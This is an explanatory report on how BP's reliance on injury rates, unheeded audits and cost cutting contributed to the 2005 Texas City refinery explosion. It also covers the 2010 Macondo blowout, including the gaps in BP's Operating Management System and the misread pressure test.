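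The study examined accidents that caused a death, environmental damage, at least $100,000 in property damage, or an order to evacuate or shelter. Facilities with at least one such accident had injury rates 24 percent lower than the others. This was because industries differ in their hazards, not because safer workplaces caused more chemical accidents. Poultry processors, for example, have many injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and far more chemicals that can explode.

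Elliott and colleagues therefore adjusted for the hazard at each site, using a measure that rose by one point each time a facility's stock of a regulated chemical doubled relative to the amount that triggers reporting. After this adjustment, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and either these accidents or chemical accidents that injured people. Separate analyses of food processors and chemical manufacturers, which covered only accidents with injuries, also found no significant link.

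This result is useful evidence against treating a low injury rate as a sign of process safety, but it does not prove that the two are unrelated. Only 53 of the facilities had one of the more serious accidents, and 95 had an accident that injured someone, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. It also compared different facilities over the same few years, and did not test whether a rising injury rate at one plant predicts accidents there.

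Injury rates may have some connection to the risk of explosion, because managers who insist on good housekeeping, training and prompt repairs could prevent both falls and leaks. Elliott and colleagues found that facilities with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year, about three times the average, seemed more likely to have chemical accidents that hurt people. This result was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that a very high injury rate is a sign of wider disorder. A low rate is much less informative, since injuries can become less frequent while alarms deteriorate.

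Injury rates also matter in themselves, because falls and vehicle accidents kill people, and a company that stopped counting them would probably have more. The Baker Panel credited BP with a relatively effective personal safety system and noted that other companies also used injury rates to judge process safety. BP's mistake was to use a reasonable measure of personal safety to judge process safety, even when it had better evidence.

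### The same measures offshore

Contractors at Texas City had just returned from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the isomerization unit exploded, Insurance Journal reported in 2012. On April 20, 2010, the day of the blowout, executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, partly to congratulate its crew on its injury record. That July, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told employees that injuries and deaths had been declining before the blowout, which he called "a terrible exception to that trend".

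BP had made some progress since Texas City. Its managers in the Gulf of Mexico received a set of indicators, known as the Maroon Book, that included leaks and fires as well as injuries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published the 2009 figures, some of which appear below.

| Indicator | BP's classification | Figure for 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of recordable injuries | Lagging | 0.9 for BP, 0.54 for contractors |
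| Losses of primary containment | Lagging | 26 for BP, 2 for contractors |
| Releases of flammable gas | Lagging | 11 for BP, none for contractors |
| Overdue plant inspections and tests | Leading | None reported |
| Major accident risk assessments completed | Leading | None reported |
| Actions closed after those assessments | Leading | None reported |

The missing figures were the ones most likely to reveal weak safeguards. The Maroon Book also had no measure of kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil, gas or water into a well that can become blowouts if the crew doesn't respond in time. Kicks had occurred on several Transocean rigs working for BP. They are common enough to count, and the time a crew takes to notice one directly measures a skill that prevents blowouts. The Deepwater Horizon crew was slow to respond to a kick on March 8, 2010, six weeks before the disaster, but neither BP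 nor Transocean investigated what this meant for safety.

BP's senior executives and board received a quarterly report with similar figures, including the number of leaks, for the company's exploration and production business worldwide. According to the CSB, the report contained no targets for these figures and no explanation of how BP would use them to improve safety.

BP also continued to reward personal safety and cost control. The performance plans of employees connected with the Macondo well included injury rates but left out several of the process safety indicators that BP was now collecting. Other safety goals in the plans concerned compliance, such as finishing a training course. A former vice president for drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, when BP also raised his production targets significantly. The vice president at the time of the blowout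 told investigators that his contract contained cost targets but no process safety goals. BP did not give them the contract, so his account is the only evidence for this. However, a former vice president said he had tried to keep leaders from pressuring the BP supervisors who oversaw work at the wells.

Transocean's bonuses followed a similar pattern. In its 2009 plan for senior executives, financial results made up 70 percent of the bonus, safety 20 percent and the construction of new rigs 10 percent. The safety portion covered the injury rate, the potential severity of incidents and the number of dangerous dropped objects. Falling tools and equipment kill people on rigs, so the last measure was sensible, but the plan contained nothing specific to blowouts.

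Eleven people died on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010, but Transocean's bonus formula still produced a safety payout of 115 percent of the target because the company's injury rate and severity score were otherwise good. The directors' compensation committee used its discretion to set the injury component to zero because of the deaths, which reduced the payout to 67.4 percent. Transocean still described 2010 as its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, it apologized, and the executives' safety bonuses went to the families of the dead.

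Transocean relied heavily on cards that rig workers filled out to describe safe or unsafe behavior they had seen. Everyone had to submit one a day. Crew members on the Deepwater Horizon said that the daily requirement led to unnecessary observations, that safety meetings focused more on the number of cards than on their content, and that some people hesitated to report problems because they feared getting a colleague disciplined. The cards were also better at catching visible lapses, such as missing safety glasses, than faults in the well, which nobody can see from the deck.

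In September 2009, about seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, told senior managers in an email that the company's supposed leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. He suggested asking rig managers how many jobs had gone ahead without the required discussion of hazards. He expected them all to answer "zero" at first, and he wanted to then ask how they knew. He wrote that they could give a meaningful answer only by going out on deck to look.

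## How internal warnings failed to change decisions

BP's managers had much better evidence of the risk of a major accident than injury rates. Between 2000 and March 2005, regulators, auditors, consultants and BP's own engineers repeatedly reported that the company was neglecting major hazards, and from 2002 many of the warnings concerned Texas City. Managers seldom disputed the findings and had requested several of the studies themselves. They usually responded with a new program that left the process units in much the same condition.

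### Grangemouth, 2000

BP's complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had three accidents in two weeks. The power distribution system failed on May 29, 2000, a steam main ruptured on June 7, and a process unit caught fire on June 10. Nobody was killed or seriously injured. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, attributed this to "good fortune".

The regulator investigated with the Scottish Environment Protection Agency and published its report in August 2003. It found that BP's group policies set high expectations that Grangemouth had not consistently met, for organizational and cultural reasons. BP's decentralized management had let strong differences develop between systems and had hindered a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. The regulator also advised company directors to monitor the risk of such accidents themselves.

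BP's own task force produced more than 800 recommendations for the Grangemouth complex, and a small team identified themes that might apply to the whole company. The three BP engineers who published the lessons in 2004 discussed cost cutting as well as indicators. They wrote that Grangemouth had "unofficially sacrificed" safety to cost reductions, and that staff under cost pressure eventually stopped asking the right questions.

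John Browne, then BP's chief executive, told employees in October 2000 that the company would learn from Grangemouth. This partly led to the group standard on process safety of May 2001, though Texas City decided that the standard required no changes there. But the Baker Panel concluded that BP had largely treated Grangemouth as three separate events. A senior manager then at another British refinery recalled that little information came out of the investigation, and that most of the lessons concerned only one of the accidents. The CSB found that a number of managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons.

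The panel suspected that BP had turned its attention away from Grangemouth because nobody had died there. It called the similarities with Texas City "striking", but accepted that no one could know whether a fuller response would have prevented the Texas City explosion.

### The studies of 2001 and 2002

In a 2001 presentation, Texas City managers predicted that a worker would die within three or four years unless the refinery improved significantly. They blamed unsafe acts for 90 percent of injuries and called for more workers to join the program of observing one another's behavior.

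Auditors from other BP sites spent a week reviewing the refinery's process safety program that year. They found that 9 percent of the recommendations from its hazard analyses were still open, some since 1993. Units had made changes without a management of change review, and some operating procedures were out of date. The auditors recommended a comprehensive check of the procedures on every unit, but four years later the isomerization unit's startup procedure was still out of date.

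A much broader warning followed in 2002. The new director of BP's South Houston site, a group of five businesses that included the refinery, thought its equipment was "in complete decline". After consulting managers in London, he ordered a study, which BP shared with executives there. The study team counted more than 80 releases of hydrocarbons in 2000 and 2001 and reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". Many inspections were overdue. The team rated personal safety as excellent but found weaknesses in maintenance, training, leadership and management of change. It described the refinery's leadership culture as both "can do" and "can't finish".

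The team recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly on infrastructure such as storage tanks, docks and utilities. It proposed a second study to establish what the process units needed, but nobody carried it out. Poor equipment condition contributed to four major accidents at Texas City in 2004 and 2005, all of them in process units, including the March 2005 explosion.

BP's vice president for refining responded to the study by asking how South Houston had "gotten into such a poor state." BP commissioned the consultants A.T. Kearney to find out. Their analysis, dated October 28, 2002, traced the refinery's problems to a decade of cuts, most of which Amoco had made before the merger.

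| Spending at Texas City | Period | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs, such as pay, training and routine maintenance | 1992–1999 | 52% |
| All maintenance | 1992–1999 | 41% |
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Capital spending on safety, environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | 78% |

The consultants found that senior managers had based maintenance budgets on the previous year's spending rather than on what the equipment needed. The refinery's managers had not challenged the cuts or raised concerns when the plant's integrity suffered. Spending had risen since 2000, but mainly because of emergency repairs and new energy and environmental projects.

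BP therefore had a diagnosis and an explanation within about three months. But on October 17, eleven days before the date of the Kearney analysis, the vice president for refining had told the refineries that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The manager of Texas City's West Plant, which included the isomerization unit, told supervisors not to compromise safety and to stop booking new training courses.

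### The audits and accidents of 2003 and 2004

In August 2003 Texas City managers presented a five-year, $150 million repair program. One slide gave two reasons for the refinery's "intolerable risk situation", "Culture" and "Money". The program again dealt mainly with infrastructure and included no specific request for the process units. That same month BP's refining management started a separate project to raise the refinery's annual operating profit by $140 million and cut more than $30 million of capital spending.

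Two assessments that September showed that little had changed. In a maintenance review, the West Plant scored below the acceptable minimum on 22 of 24 elements. Staff reported that a lack of money had stopped most action items arising from equipment failures. Auditors checking compliance with GHSER, BP's group-wide safety policy, found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment in poor condition. They also found that managers let safety actions become overdue and stay overdue "without intervention". The South Houston director was disappointed because, he said, "many things have shown up before".

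The auditors' first recommendation was that leaders stop tolerating exceptions to safety rules, meaning overdue actions, late inspections and unaddressed major risks. The refinery's follow-up plan cited measures in the 2005 budget, more than a year away, as its response on the condition of the equipment.

In March 2004 a furnace pipe ruptured in another West Plant unit and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. An inspector had recommended examining that piping in 2003, but nobody did. Near the end of a maintenance shutdown, staff found that the pipe had thinned but restarted the unit without repairing it. BP's investigators wrote that people at the refinery justified "putting off repairs to the future" and that "bad news is not encouraged". The refinery's maintenance manager and the head of the West Plant were both on the investigating team, so the people in charge of repairs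 knew these findings. A year later, staff restarted the isomerization unit with a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve that managers knew to be faulty.

Also that March, BP's internal auditors in London summarized 35 GHSER audits from across the company. They found weak leadership and accountability in 28 business units. Units often assessed risks incompletely, did not understand or address their major hazards, and widely tolerated breaches of basic safety rules. The chief executive of refining and marketing responded by telling unit leaders to check compliance with BP's "Golden Rules", which mostly covered personal safety matters such as working at heights, lifting loads and entering confined spaces.

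Two more accidents at Texas City killed three workers that year. In November the refinery's leaders gathered all the supervisors and showed them photographs of the 23 people who had died there since 1974. One slide was titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The leaders acknowledged that the refinery had to control process hazards much better, but in their action items they stressed following work rules.

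### The last warnings before the explosion

The South Houston director, who had become head of the refinery in spring 2004, hired Telos late that year to establish the "brutal facts" about the refinery's safety culture. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including 69 supervisors. They reported in January 2005 that production pressure, time pressure and understaffing were the main causes of accidents at Texas City, and that people there had "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers gave many accounts of reporting a dangerous condition and being told that "the unit cannot come down now". Senior contractors, who could compare sites, pointed out hazards that they said other plants in the area did not have.

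The workers' account agreed with the maintenance review, the audits and the fire investigation, and the contractors had no obvious reason to single out one customer. This makes it less likely that workers exaggerated the danger, although a survey mainly measures what people believe. The refinery's leaders accepted the report. The head of the refinery wrote that the evidence was "strong and clear" and took responsibility for the results.

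In February he and his colleagues presented the Telos findings to the two vice presidents who oversaw the refinery, along with the three deaths of 2004, the low closure rate for process safety action items and a "D" grade for the share of time the equipment was available. On February 20 the refinery's health and safety manager wrote in an email, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening". The refinery's safety plan for 2005, dated March 15, eight days before the explosion, listed as a key risk that Texas City would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

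Anyone who knew the refinery's history could have made that last prediction, because 23 deaths in 30 years is about one every 16 months, and the prediction covered 18. The plan's list of process safety risks is more significant. It included the inspection of safety-critical instruments and the competence of operators and supervisors, and problems with both contributed to the explosion.

None of the warnings identified the raffinate splitter, the tower that overfilled. The process safety audits of 2001 and 2004 both covered the isomerization unit but made no findings specific to it. Managers who took every warning seriously might still have missed the danger of overfilling the tower. But they would have had reason to repair known faults before a startup, train operators for abnormal conditions and finish the system the 2002 study had recommended for reporting when a unit left its operating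 limits.

### What reached executives and the board

Staff merged Texas City's annual safety report with those of the other refineries, and managers of refining and marketing then condensed the result for the chief executive. The board's Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee received a further summary. Because each step removed detail, the chief executive's report for 2004 could leave out the three deaths.

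The two investigations disagree about how much the board knew. The CSB stated that the safety reports to executives and the board did not mention the refinery's three major accidents of 2004. But the Baker Panel reproduced extracts from the committee's reports, and the report for 2003 mentions the Texas City fire of early 2004 and attributes it to long-standing failings in process safety. The CSB's statement is therefore too broad, at least about the fire.

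For three years running, the committee's reports also described failures to follow BP's own safety policies, and the 2004 report acknowledged "no material improvement" in the tolerance of rule-breaking. Management proposed new measures each time. In 2002 it promised to monitor overdue inspections and losses of containment across the company, but the panel found no results for either in the later reports.

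The 2003 report instead gave totals for all of BP. Major incidents related to equipment integrity had fallen from 63 to 37 in a year. The panel objected that such incidents are too infrequent for a one-year change to mean much. The company-wide total also hid the growing number of leaks at Texas City.

No director was specifically responsible for safety or had a background in refining or process safety, although official British guidance had recommended since 2001 that boards appoint a health and safety director. The panel concluded that the board had not ensured, "as a best practice", that management put an effective process safety system in place. It chose those words to avoid implying that the directors had broken the law. The panel never met the board and relied on the committee's reports, parts of its minutes and interviews with managers.

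Merged reports may help explain the board's inaction but not that of the refining executives, who had received the 2002 study, visited the site and seen the Telos findings directly. The refinery's head said they were "very complimentary" about its progress, and they had decided not to step in because injury rates were improving.

### Why corrective work stayed unfinished

An audit reduces risk only if someone fixes what the auditors find. At the end of 2004, Texas City had closed 33 percent of the action items from its process safety investigations, and the isomerization unit had closed 31 percent. The refinery had also reached only 40 percent of the milestones in its process safety plan for the year. In March of that year, auditors found that many relief valves lacked calculations to show that they were the right size, a problem the refinery had known about for around ten years.

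A plant that investigates more incidents generates more action items, so having recent items open at the end of a year does not always indicate neglect. But this does not explain items dating from 1993 or a ten-year gap in the relief valve records.

Lack of money held up some of the work, and managers had too many other tasks. The Baker Panel found that BP's head office had sent its US refineries one program after another, on subjects from driving to environmental compliance, without extra funds or much guidance on priorities. Refinery managers called these programs "unfunded mandates", and workers spoke of the "flavor of the month".

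Frequent changes of leadership made matters worse. Texas City had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003, so a manager could easily inherit an action item and leave it to a successor. The Telos consultants said that they had never seen so many leadership changes in so short a time, and that safety initiatives lasted no longer than the leaders who started them.

Nobody at BP was looking for recurring findings, either. The company did not review its refineries' old process safety audits for signs of systemic problems until 2006.

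### How findings about management became discipline for workers

The auditors who reviewed the 35 units in 2004 criticized leaders at least as much as workers, but Texas City's response to their findings focused mainly on the workforce. On instructions from the head of refining and marketing, the refinery reviewed how well people followed rules for hazardous jobs and found that they generally complied, with some variation between units and tasks. The refinery's leaders nevertheless announced "zero tolerance for willful non-compliance" and introduced two programs. "Compliance Delivery" was meant to hold workers to the site's rules, and "Just Culture" set out when managers should punish workers for breaking them.

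Discipline could not repair thinning pipes or close overdue action items, but there were reasons to use it. The auditors had found widespread tolerance of rule-breaking, and strict rules about entering tanks or working at heights save lives. "Just Culture" was also supposed to spare people who made genuine mistakes.

The accident that killed two workers in September 2004 showed the weakness of this approach. Three men opened a pipe joint on a pump system they believed was isolated. A valve behind the joint was leaking, a second valve hid the pressure, and the pipe had no bleed valve to check for it. Hot water and steam burned all three men. The refinery's head concluded that they had followed the established procedure for isolating the pump and had broken no work rules, and the investigators recommended better procedures and bleed valves. Yet when he met BP's senior executives in October,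 the presentation blamed the refinery's safety problems mainly on casual compliance and workers' tolerance of personal risk.

Fear of punishment can also stop workers from reporting problems. In 2003, the GHSER auditors named the refinery's "blame" culture as one of its most important weaknesses, and the safety plan of March 2005 acknowledged that people were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". In the Baker Panel's survey, carried out after the explosion, 46 percent of Texas City operators disagreed that management cared more about correcting hazards than about assigning blame after an incident, compared with 7 percent at BP's refinery at Cherry Point, Washington. BP's confidential telephone line received only two concerns about process safety from the five US refineries in 2005.

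### Budget targets and repairs

In 1999, after the merger with Amoco, BP's chief executive set business units a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining and marketing told refinery leaders to treat it as a directive. According to the CSB, one refinery leader considered the cut unsafe after years of earlier reductions and refused to make it in full. Texas City cut its fixed costs by about 23 percent in a single year. Managers reduced spending on maintenance, inspection staff, safety committee meetings and fire drills. They also broke up the central training organization, whose staff eventually fell from 28 to eight.

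BP began raising its US refinery budgets in 2002, and maintenance spending at Texas City grew by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004. Much of that increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. BP also used figures from the benchmarking firm Solomon Associates to compare Texas City with similar refineries, and concluded that the refinery was spending 25 percent too much on maintenance. In 2004 the refinery set a goal of closing this gap. The comparison was misleading because a plant in poor condition needs more repairs than a well-kept one, and Solomon did not measure process safety.

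In July 2004 the refinery's leaders told the head of refining and marketing that they would rely on "people-dependent" controls wherever possible instead of buying new hardware. They acknowledged that this would leave staff a "shrinking margin for human error" and require investment in people. By then the refinery had lost most of its training staff.

Late in 2004, BP's refining leaders asked for another 25 percent cut, this time in the 2005 capital budget. The first draft reduced spending on safety and on keeping the plant in safe working order. The refinery's head argued that the cut was too deep and negotiated to recover less than half of it. In February 2005, his team asked the vice presidents to restore another $41 million in the 2006 budget.

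### Did BP knowingly withhold money for safety?

The CSB concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure from BP's executives had "impaired process safety performance at Texas City". Many readers thought the Baker Panel disagreed. When the panel's report appeared in January 2007, Ellis's CNNMoney article *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* reported that the panel had found no evidence that BP intentionally scrimped on safety to cut costs, and presented this as contradicting the CSB.

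The panel wrote that it "did not develop or identify sufficient information" to decide whether BP had deliberately held back money for safety in order to save costs. It had not seen the refineries' detailed budget requests, so it could not tell which ones BP had reduced or refused. It did say, in the next sentence of its summary, that BP had not always allocated enough resources to sustain a high level of process safety.

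The two findings are compatible because the CSB examined how the cuts affected the refinery, while the panel could not determine what BP's managers intended. A manager who cuts every budget by 25 percent can weaken inspection and training without ever rejecting a particular safety project.

BP's vice president for refining told the panel he knew of no case where BP had refused a refinery money to fix a known safety problem. He also acknowledged that BP had underinvested in some refineries. Both statements could be true if refinery managers had stopped asking for money, as Kearney's account of cuts accepted "without challenge" suggests. Browne gave employees a similar explanation in October 2006. He said refining had learned to "make do" when money was short, and that a business used to going without something stops noticing it is missing.

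This explanation fits the 2005 budget negotiations less well. The refinery's head did ask for money to maintain the plant, and the executives gave him less than he wanted even though they knew about the deaths and the poor condition of the equipment. This shows that they weighed repairs against a financial target, but not that they turned down a specific repair that they knew people's lives depended on.

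More money would not necessarily have prevented the explosion. The panel noted that the refineries with the most reliable equipment are often not the biggest spenders on maintenance. The 2005 cut also came too late to explain much about the state of the plant that March. The older cuts are more clearly connected to the accident, through the loss of training staff and the repeated decisions not to pay for a flare. Cost is a weaker explanation for the faulty level transmitter, which supervisors left unrepaired because the schedule allowed no time.

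## BP's new management system and why it did not reach the Macondo well

After Texas City, BP wrote a much stronger safety management system, the Operating Management System (OMS). It dealt with process safety in detail, and on paper it covered BP's drilling projects, including those on contractors' rigs. BP began introducing OMS widely about two years before the Macondo well blew out in April 2010, but the team responsible for the well had assessed its risks with a process from 2001 that was meant to make drilling more efficient.

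### What the Baker Panel recommended and what BP accepted

The Baker Panel made ten recommendations in January 2007. It asked BP's corporate management to lead on process safety and set goals for it, and the company to build an "integrated and comprehensive" system for finding and reducing process safety risks at its US refineries. It also asked BP to develop expertise at every level, from executives to refinery workers, and to build a trusting safety culture, measured with regular anonymous surveys. Other recommendations dealt with accountability, indicators and audits. The ninth was for an independent expert to report on BP's progress, and the tenth was for BP to become a recognized industry leader in process safety.

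BP accepted all ten of the panel's recommendations. In its *Statement on Safety Report* (2007), issued the day the panel reported, the company promised to carry them out at its five US refineries and to plan how to apply the lessons elsewhere. The Independent reported that BP had also agreed to five years of monitoring.

The refineries therefore had specific recommendations, milestones and a monitor, while the drilling business had a general promise. In the report for 2009, the monitor wrote that the refineries had met virtually all of that year's milestones on schedule, and that BP had developed most of the new systems and standards but still had much work to do to implement them fully. These findings appear in *Lessons Learned* (2011), part of the National Commission's report on the oil spill. The monitor's task covered the US refineries, the managers above them, and BP's executives and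 board, but not BP's wells.

### What OMS required

With OMS, BP tried to go further than the panel had asked, using one system for the whole company. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board described it as more structured and rigorous than GHSER, the policy it replaced. Each operating unit had to identify its process safety hazards, assess the risks and keep an annually updated register of specific measures for reducing them. At least once a year, the unit also had to compare its operations with the OMS standards and list the gaps.

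Engineering standards described the methods, which included a form of process hazard analysis and layers of protection analysis, in which engineers judge whether the independent safeguards against an accident are strong enough. Another standard called for designers to consider removing a hazard altogether before adding safeguards against it. Anyone applying that rule to the Texas City blowdown drum would have had to ask why it vented to the open air.

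Drilling had its own OMS document, the Drilling and Well Operations Practice of October 2008. It required staff to report well control incidents and to agree on a bridging document with the drilling contractor.

BP left daily safety on a contractor's rig to the contractor's own system, and OMS did not require contractors such as Transocean to adopt BP's. OMS still governed how BP planned and supervised its wells. BP's contracts also had to support OMS, and BP was to try to amend existing contracts that did not, either immediately or at renewal.

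Using the contractor's system instead of BP's was reasonable in principle. A Transocean safety manager testified that a vessel could not run two management systems at once, and a crew that works for several oil companies needs one set of rules. But the arrangement could prevent blowouts only if the contractor's system addressed them properly or the bridging document filled the gaps.

### What governed the well instead

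BP announced OMS in 2006, piloted it in 2007 and began a large rollout in 2008. In 2009 it reported that the rollout was 80 percent complete across the company, and by December it said this included the Gulf of Mexico. But a BP employee told the CSB that the Gulf drilling unit "had just started this year", meaning 2010. Evidently, BP could count a regional business as covered while the people designing its wells were still using the old methods.

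BP planned the Macondo well using "Beyond the Best", a process it had developed in 2001. The process had five planning stages, with a review at each. It defined risks as "uncertain future events" that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". Staff could record a risk under cost or schedule as well as safety or environment, and the definition did not direct them to look for major accidents first.

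BP staff knew about this weakness. A draft plan for the Gulf drilling unit, dated January 2010, described the use of the process as fragmented, with no single person accountable for risk management and little understanding of what OMS required. It also found that in many cases major accident risks were "not included in register and subsequently not addressed as expected". The Macondo team completed its risk register later that month, and nobody revised it in light of these findings.

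The register rated the impact of losing control of the well as "medium", at $1 million to $3 million, and considered only the cost. The CSB concluded that this figure described the loss of the hole itself, presumably because of stuck pipe or drilling fluid escaping into the rock, both of which had already happened at Macondo. The team also listed uncertainty about pressures in the rock, which can lead to a kick, and again rated it medium for cost, but it had not assessed the consequences of a blowout.

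The rating determined what the team did next. BP's policy was to reduce risks until they were "as low as reasonably practicable". Strictly, that phrase means a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But the tool in the Macondo register required further action on a medium risk only "where cost beneficial". The team accepted the well control risk and proposed no additional measures. The CSB found no record that the team had examined whether the barriers against a blowout would work.

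### How contractors' rigs were left out

In June 2008 BP issued a standard for major accident risk studies because it had concluded that ordinary risk assessments did not deal adequately with very unlikely but very harmful events. Staff had to identify possible major accidents, estimate their likelihood and consequences, and show that the total risk was falling over time. Where a contractor did the work, BP was to "endeavor" to carry out the study with the contractor's cooperation.

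In January 2010 BP named loss of well control as one of the two greatest major accident risks of its Gulf drilling unit, and it put the Deepwater Horizon in its "high risk" category. But BP carried out no major accident risk study with the Deepwater Horizon or any other contracted rig. Its plans for better barriers and controls applied only to rigs it owned, and in early 2010 it owned one drilling rig in the Gulf, Thunder Horse.

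A joint study could have drawn on information Transocean already had. In its well control report for 2009, Transocean wrote that "the biggest concern" was gas reaching the riser, the pipe between the sea floor and the rig, and forcing out its contents. This had happened six times in the previous year. Transocean advised crews to treat every positive indicator as a kick and close the well quickly. The Deepwater Horizon crew did neither in time on April 20.

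When BP amended the safety terms of its Deepwater Horizon contract in September 2009, it added provisions from GHSER, which OMS had replaced the year before. The amendment also contained some process safety requirements, including hazard studies, but they would take effect only when the contract was renewed in September 2010, five months after the blowout.

The bridging document was five pages long. Its main table covered fall protection, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving. Only incident reporting could have had much to do with a blowout. The document also provided for a joint steering team to resolve gaps between the companies, but set no date for forming it. In February 2010, a BP team examined the bridging documents for its contracted rigs and found most of them outdated or poorly understood.

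Transocean's own system did not make up for this. Its major hazard assessment for the Deepwater Horizon dated from 2004, although company policy required updates. It rated a blowout as extremely severe but unlikely, because none had happened on that rig, and recommended no further action. Transocean used a more demanding type of assessment in countries whose regulators required it.

BP had considered a remedy two years before the blowout. In May 2008, the leaders of its Gulf drilling unit saw a presentation, prompted partly by the Baker Panel's report, that included the question "How do we engage contractors to manage risk?" The proposal was for BP and its contractors to go through "bowtie" diagrams together. These place an accident in the middle, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other and the barriers in between. BP and the contractor would then agree on who was responsible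 for each barrier, and BP would change its contracts if necessary.

Staff drafted a work plan that month, but the CSB found little evidence that BP pursued the part about contractors. The drilling unit did not formally introduce bowties, even to its own staff, until January 2010, and no document shows that either company used them at Macondo.

### The last nine days at Macondo

On April 20, the crew's job was to plug the well for later use, which is called temporary abandonment. The gaps in BP's system affected a decision made in planning this work.

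According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), BP's decision to have the Deepwater Horizon install a lockdown sleeve led to several other choices. The sleeve holds the top of the well's inner pipe in place during production. Crews normally install it later, but a BP engineer calculated that having the Deepwater Horizon do it would save five and a half days of rig time and more than $2 million. To protect the sleeve, the team decided to install it last. Setting it would take 100,000 pounds of force, which the team planned to get by hanging about 3,000 feet of pipe below it. The cement plug near the top of the well therefore had to go unusually deep, 3,300 feet below the seabed. The team also wanted to set the plug in seawater, so the crew would first have to remove the heavy mud down to that depth.

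This would reduce the pressure holding back the oil and gas. The pressure of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch, is about 0.052 times its density in pounds per gallon times its height in feet. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs about 8.6, so replacing 8,367 feet of mud, from the rig down to the plug, would lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by roughly 2,350 pounds per square inch. Until the crew set the plug, the cement at the bottom would be the only barrier inside the well.

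The plan went through at least four versions in nine days:

| Version | Test of the well under reduced pressure | Upper cement plug | Lockdown sleeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 12 | None | 933 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Before the plug |
| April 14 | After the plug, using light oil | 3,300 feet below the seabed, in mud | After the plug |
| April 15–16 | Before the plug | 3,300 feet below the seabed, in seawater | After the plug |
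| April 20 | Before the plug, partway through replacing the mud | 3,300 feet below the seabed, in seawater | After the plug |

At least one change improved the plan. The April 14 version would have tested the upper plug instead of the cement at the bottom, while the final version exposed the bottom cement to a more realistic drop in pressure. But the crew first saw the final version at an 11 a.m. meeting on the day of the blowout, and the plan did not explain how to perform the test or what result would count as a failure.

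In March 2009, BP's Gulf drilling unit had issued management of change guidelines that called for a written justification and a team review of the possible effects. The Macondo engineers completed such a review for the well's final steel casing, and it mentioned the cement job. They did none for the changes to the pressure test or for the decision to remove so much mud before setting a second barrier. The BP wells team leader later said that he did not consider the changes significant and that the team had experience with such tests. BP circulated several of the changes in emails and short "Ops Notes", which needed no formal approval.

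The team also treated substitute materials as "replacement in kind", the category that BP managers had used to defend the new blowdown drum at Texas City. The Macondo design called for foamed cement, but the team used leftover cement from another well, which contained a foam-suppressing additive. The crew separated the mud from the seawater with a thick leftover fluid that was meant for sealing cracks in rock and that nobody had tested as a spacer.

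The spacer probably made the pressure test harder to interpret. In this negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for signs of oil or gas coming in. If the well is sealed, nothing flows and the pressure does not build. On April 20, the pressure in the drillpipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, while the kill line, a narrow pipe connected to the same well, showed no flow. The two readings should have agreed. The CSB thought spacer had probably plugged the kill line.

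Experienced Transocean crew members suggested that mud in the riser was pressing down on a closed seal and raising the drillpipe pressure, which they called a "bladder effect". BP's well site leaders, its supervisors on the rig, accepted this explanation, although the National Commission's lawyers considered it implausible on its face. The crew decided that the lack of flow from the kill line meant the well had passed the test, and went on to replace the mud in the riser.

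Neither company had written a proper procedure for the test. BP said after the accident that it had provided "broad, operational guidelines" and expected the crew to follow its usual practice. Transocean said BP was responsible for writing the procedure. Transocean's generic instructions for replacing mud in the riser included a warning about spilled mud on the deck but no mention of a possible kick.

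A management of change review would have given engineers a chance to question the spacer, specify the expected readings and tell the crew to stop if the two pressures differed. Such a review might still have failed. Senior managers approved one for the casing that did not cover the difficulty of using foamed cement or include an instruction for the crew to watch for signs that the cement had not sealed.

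BP maintained that its abandonment procedure was necessary in the circumstances. The National Commission's lawyers replied that BP could have avoided the extra risk with a few simple changes. Both were addressing the design of the plan, and neither gave a reason for leaving out a review.

### Late, limited or ignored

Some of the evidence suggests that OMS arrived too late, but BP also had rules that did not cover the dangerous work and others that its staff did not follow.

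| BP's safeguard | What happened at Macondo | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 standard for assessing safety and operating risks | The Gulf business was not due to comply until June 2010 | Late rollout |
| Process safety terms in the Transocean contract | They were due to take effect in September 2010 | Late rollout |
| Staged reviews of the well plan | They did not normally include the abandonment plan | Limited scope |
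| Bridging document | It dealt almost entirely with personal safety | Limited scope |
| Management of change review | The team changed the pressure test without one | Non-adherence |
| Reports of well control incidents | The team did not enter the March 8 kick in BP's reporting system | Non-adherence |

A faster rollout would have given the team a better risk register and might have led to a stronger contract. It would not necessarily have put the pressure test through a management of change review, because the guidelines for such reviews were already in force and the wells team leader thought the changes too minor to need one. It also would not have provided detailed instructions for the test, which BP's drilling standard did not cover.

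The categories sometimes overlap. After the blowout, a BP supervisor said he had not known that the drilling standard required a report on the March 8 kick. BP had issued the standard in 2008 but did not begin training its Gulf well site leaders in it until April 14, 2010. Staff broke the rule partly because BP had introduced the standard so slowly. The missing major accident risk study is also hard to classify. BP's standard covered contractors, but because it used the word "endeavor," managers could do nothing without clearly breaking it.

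### How far investigators blamed the management system

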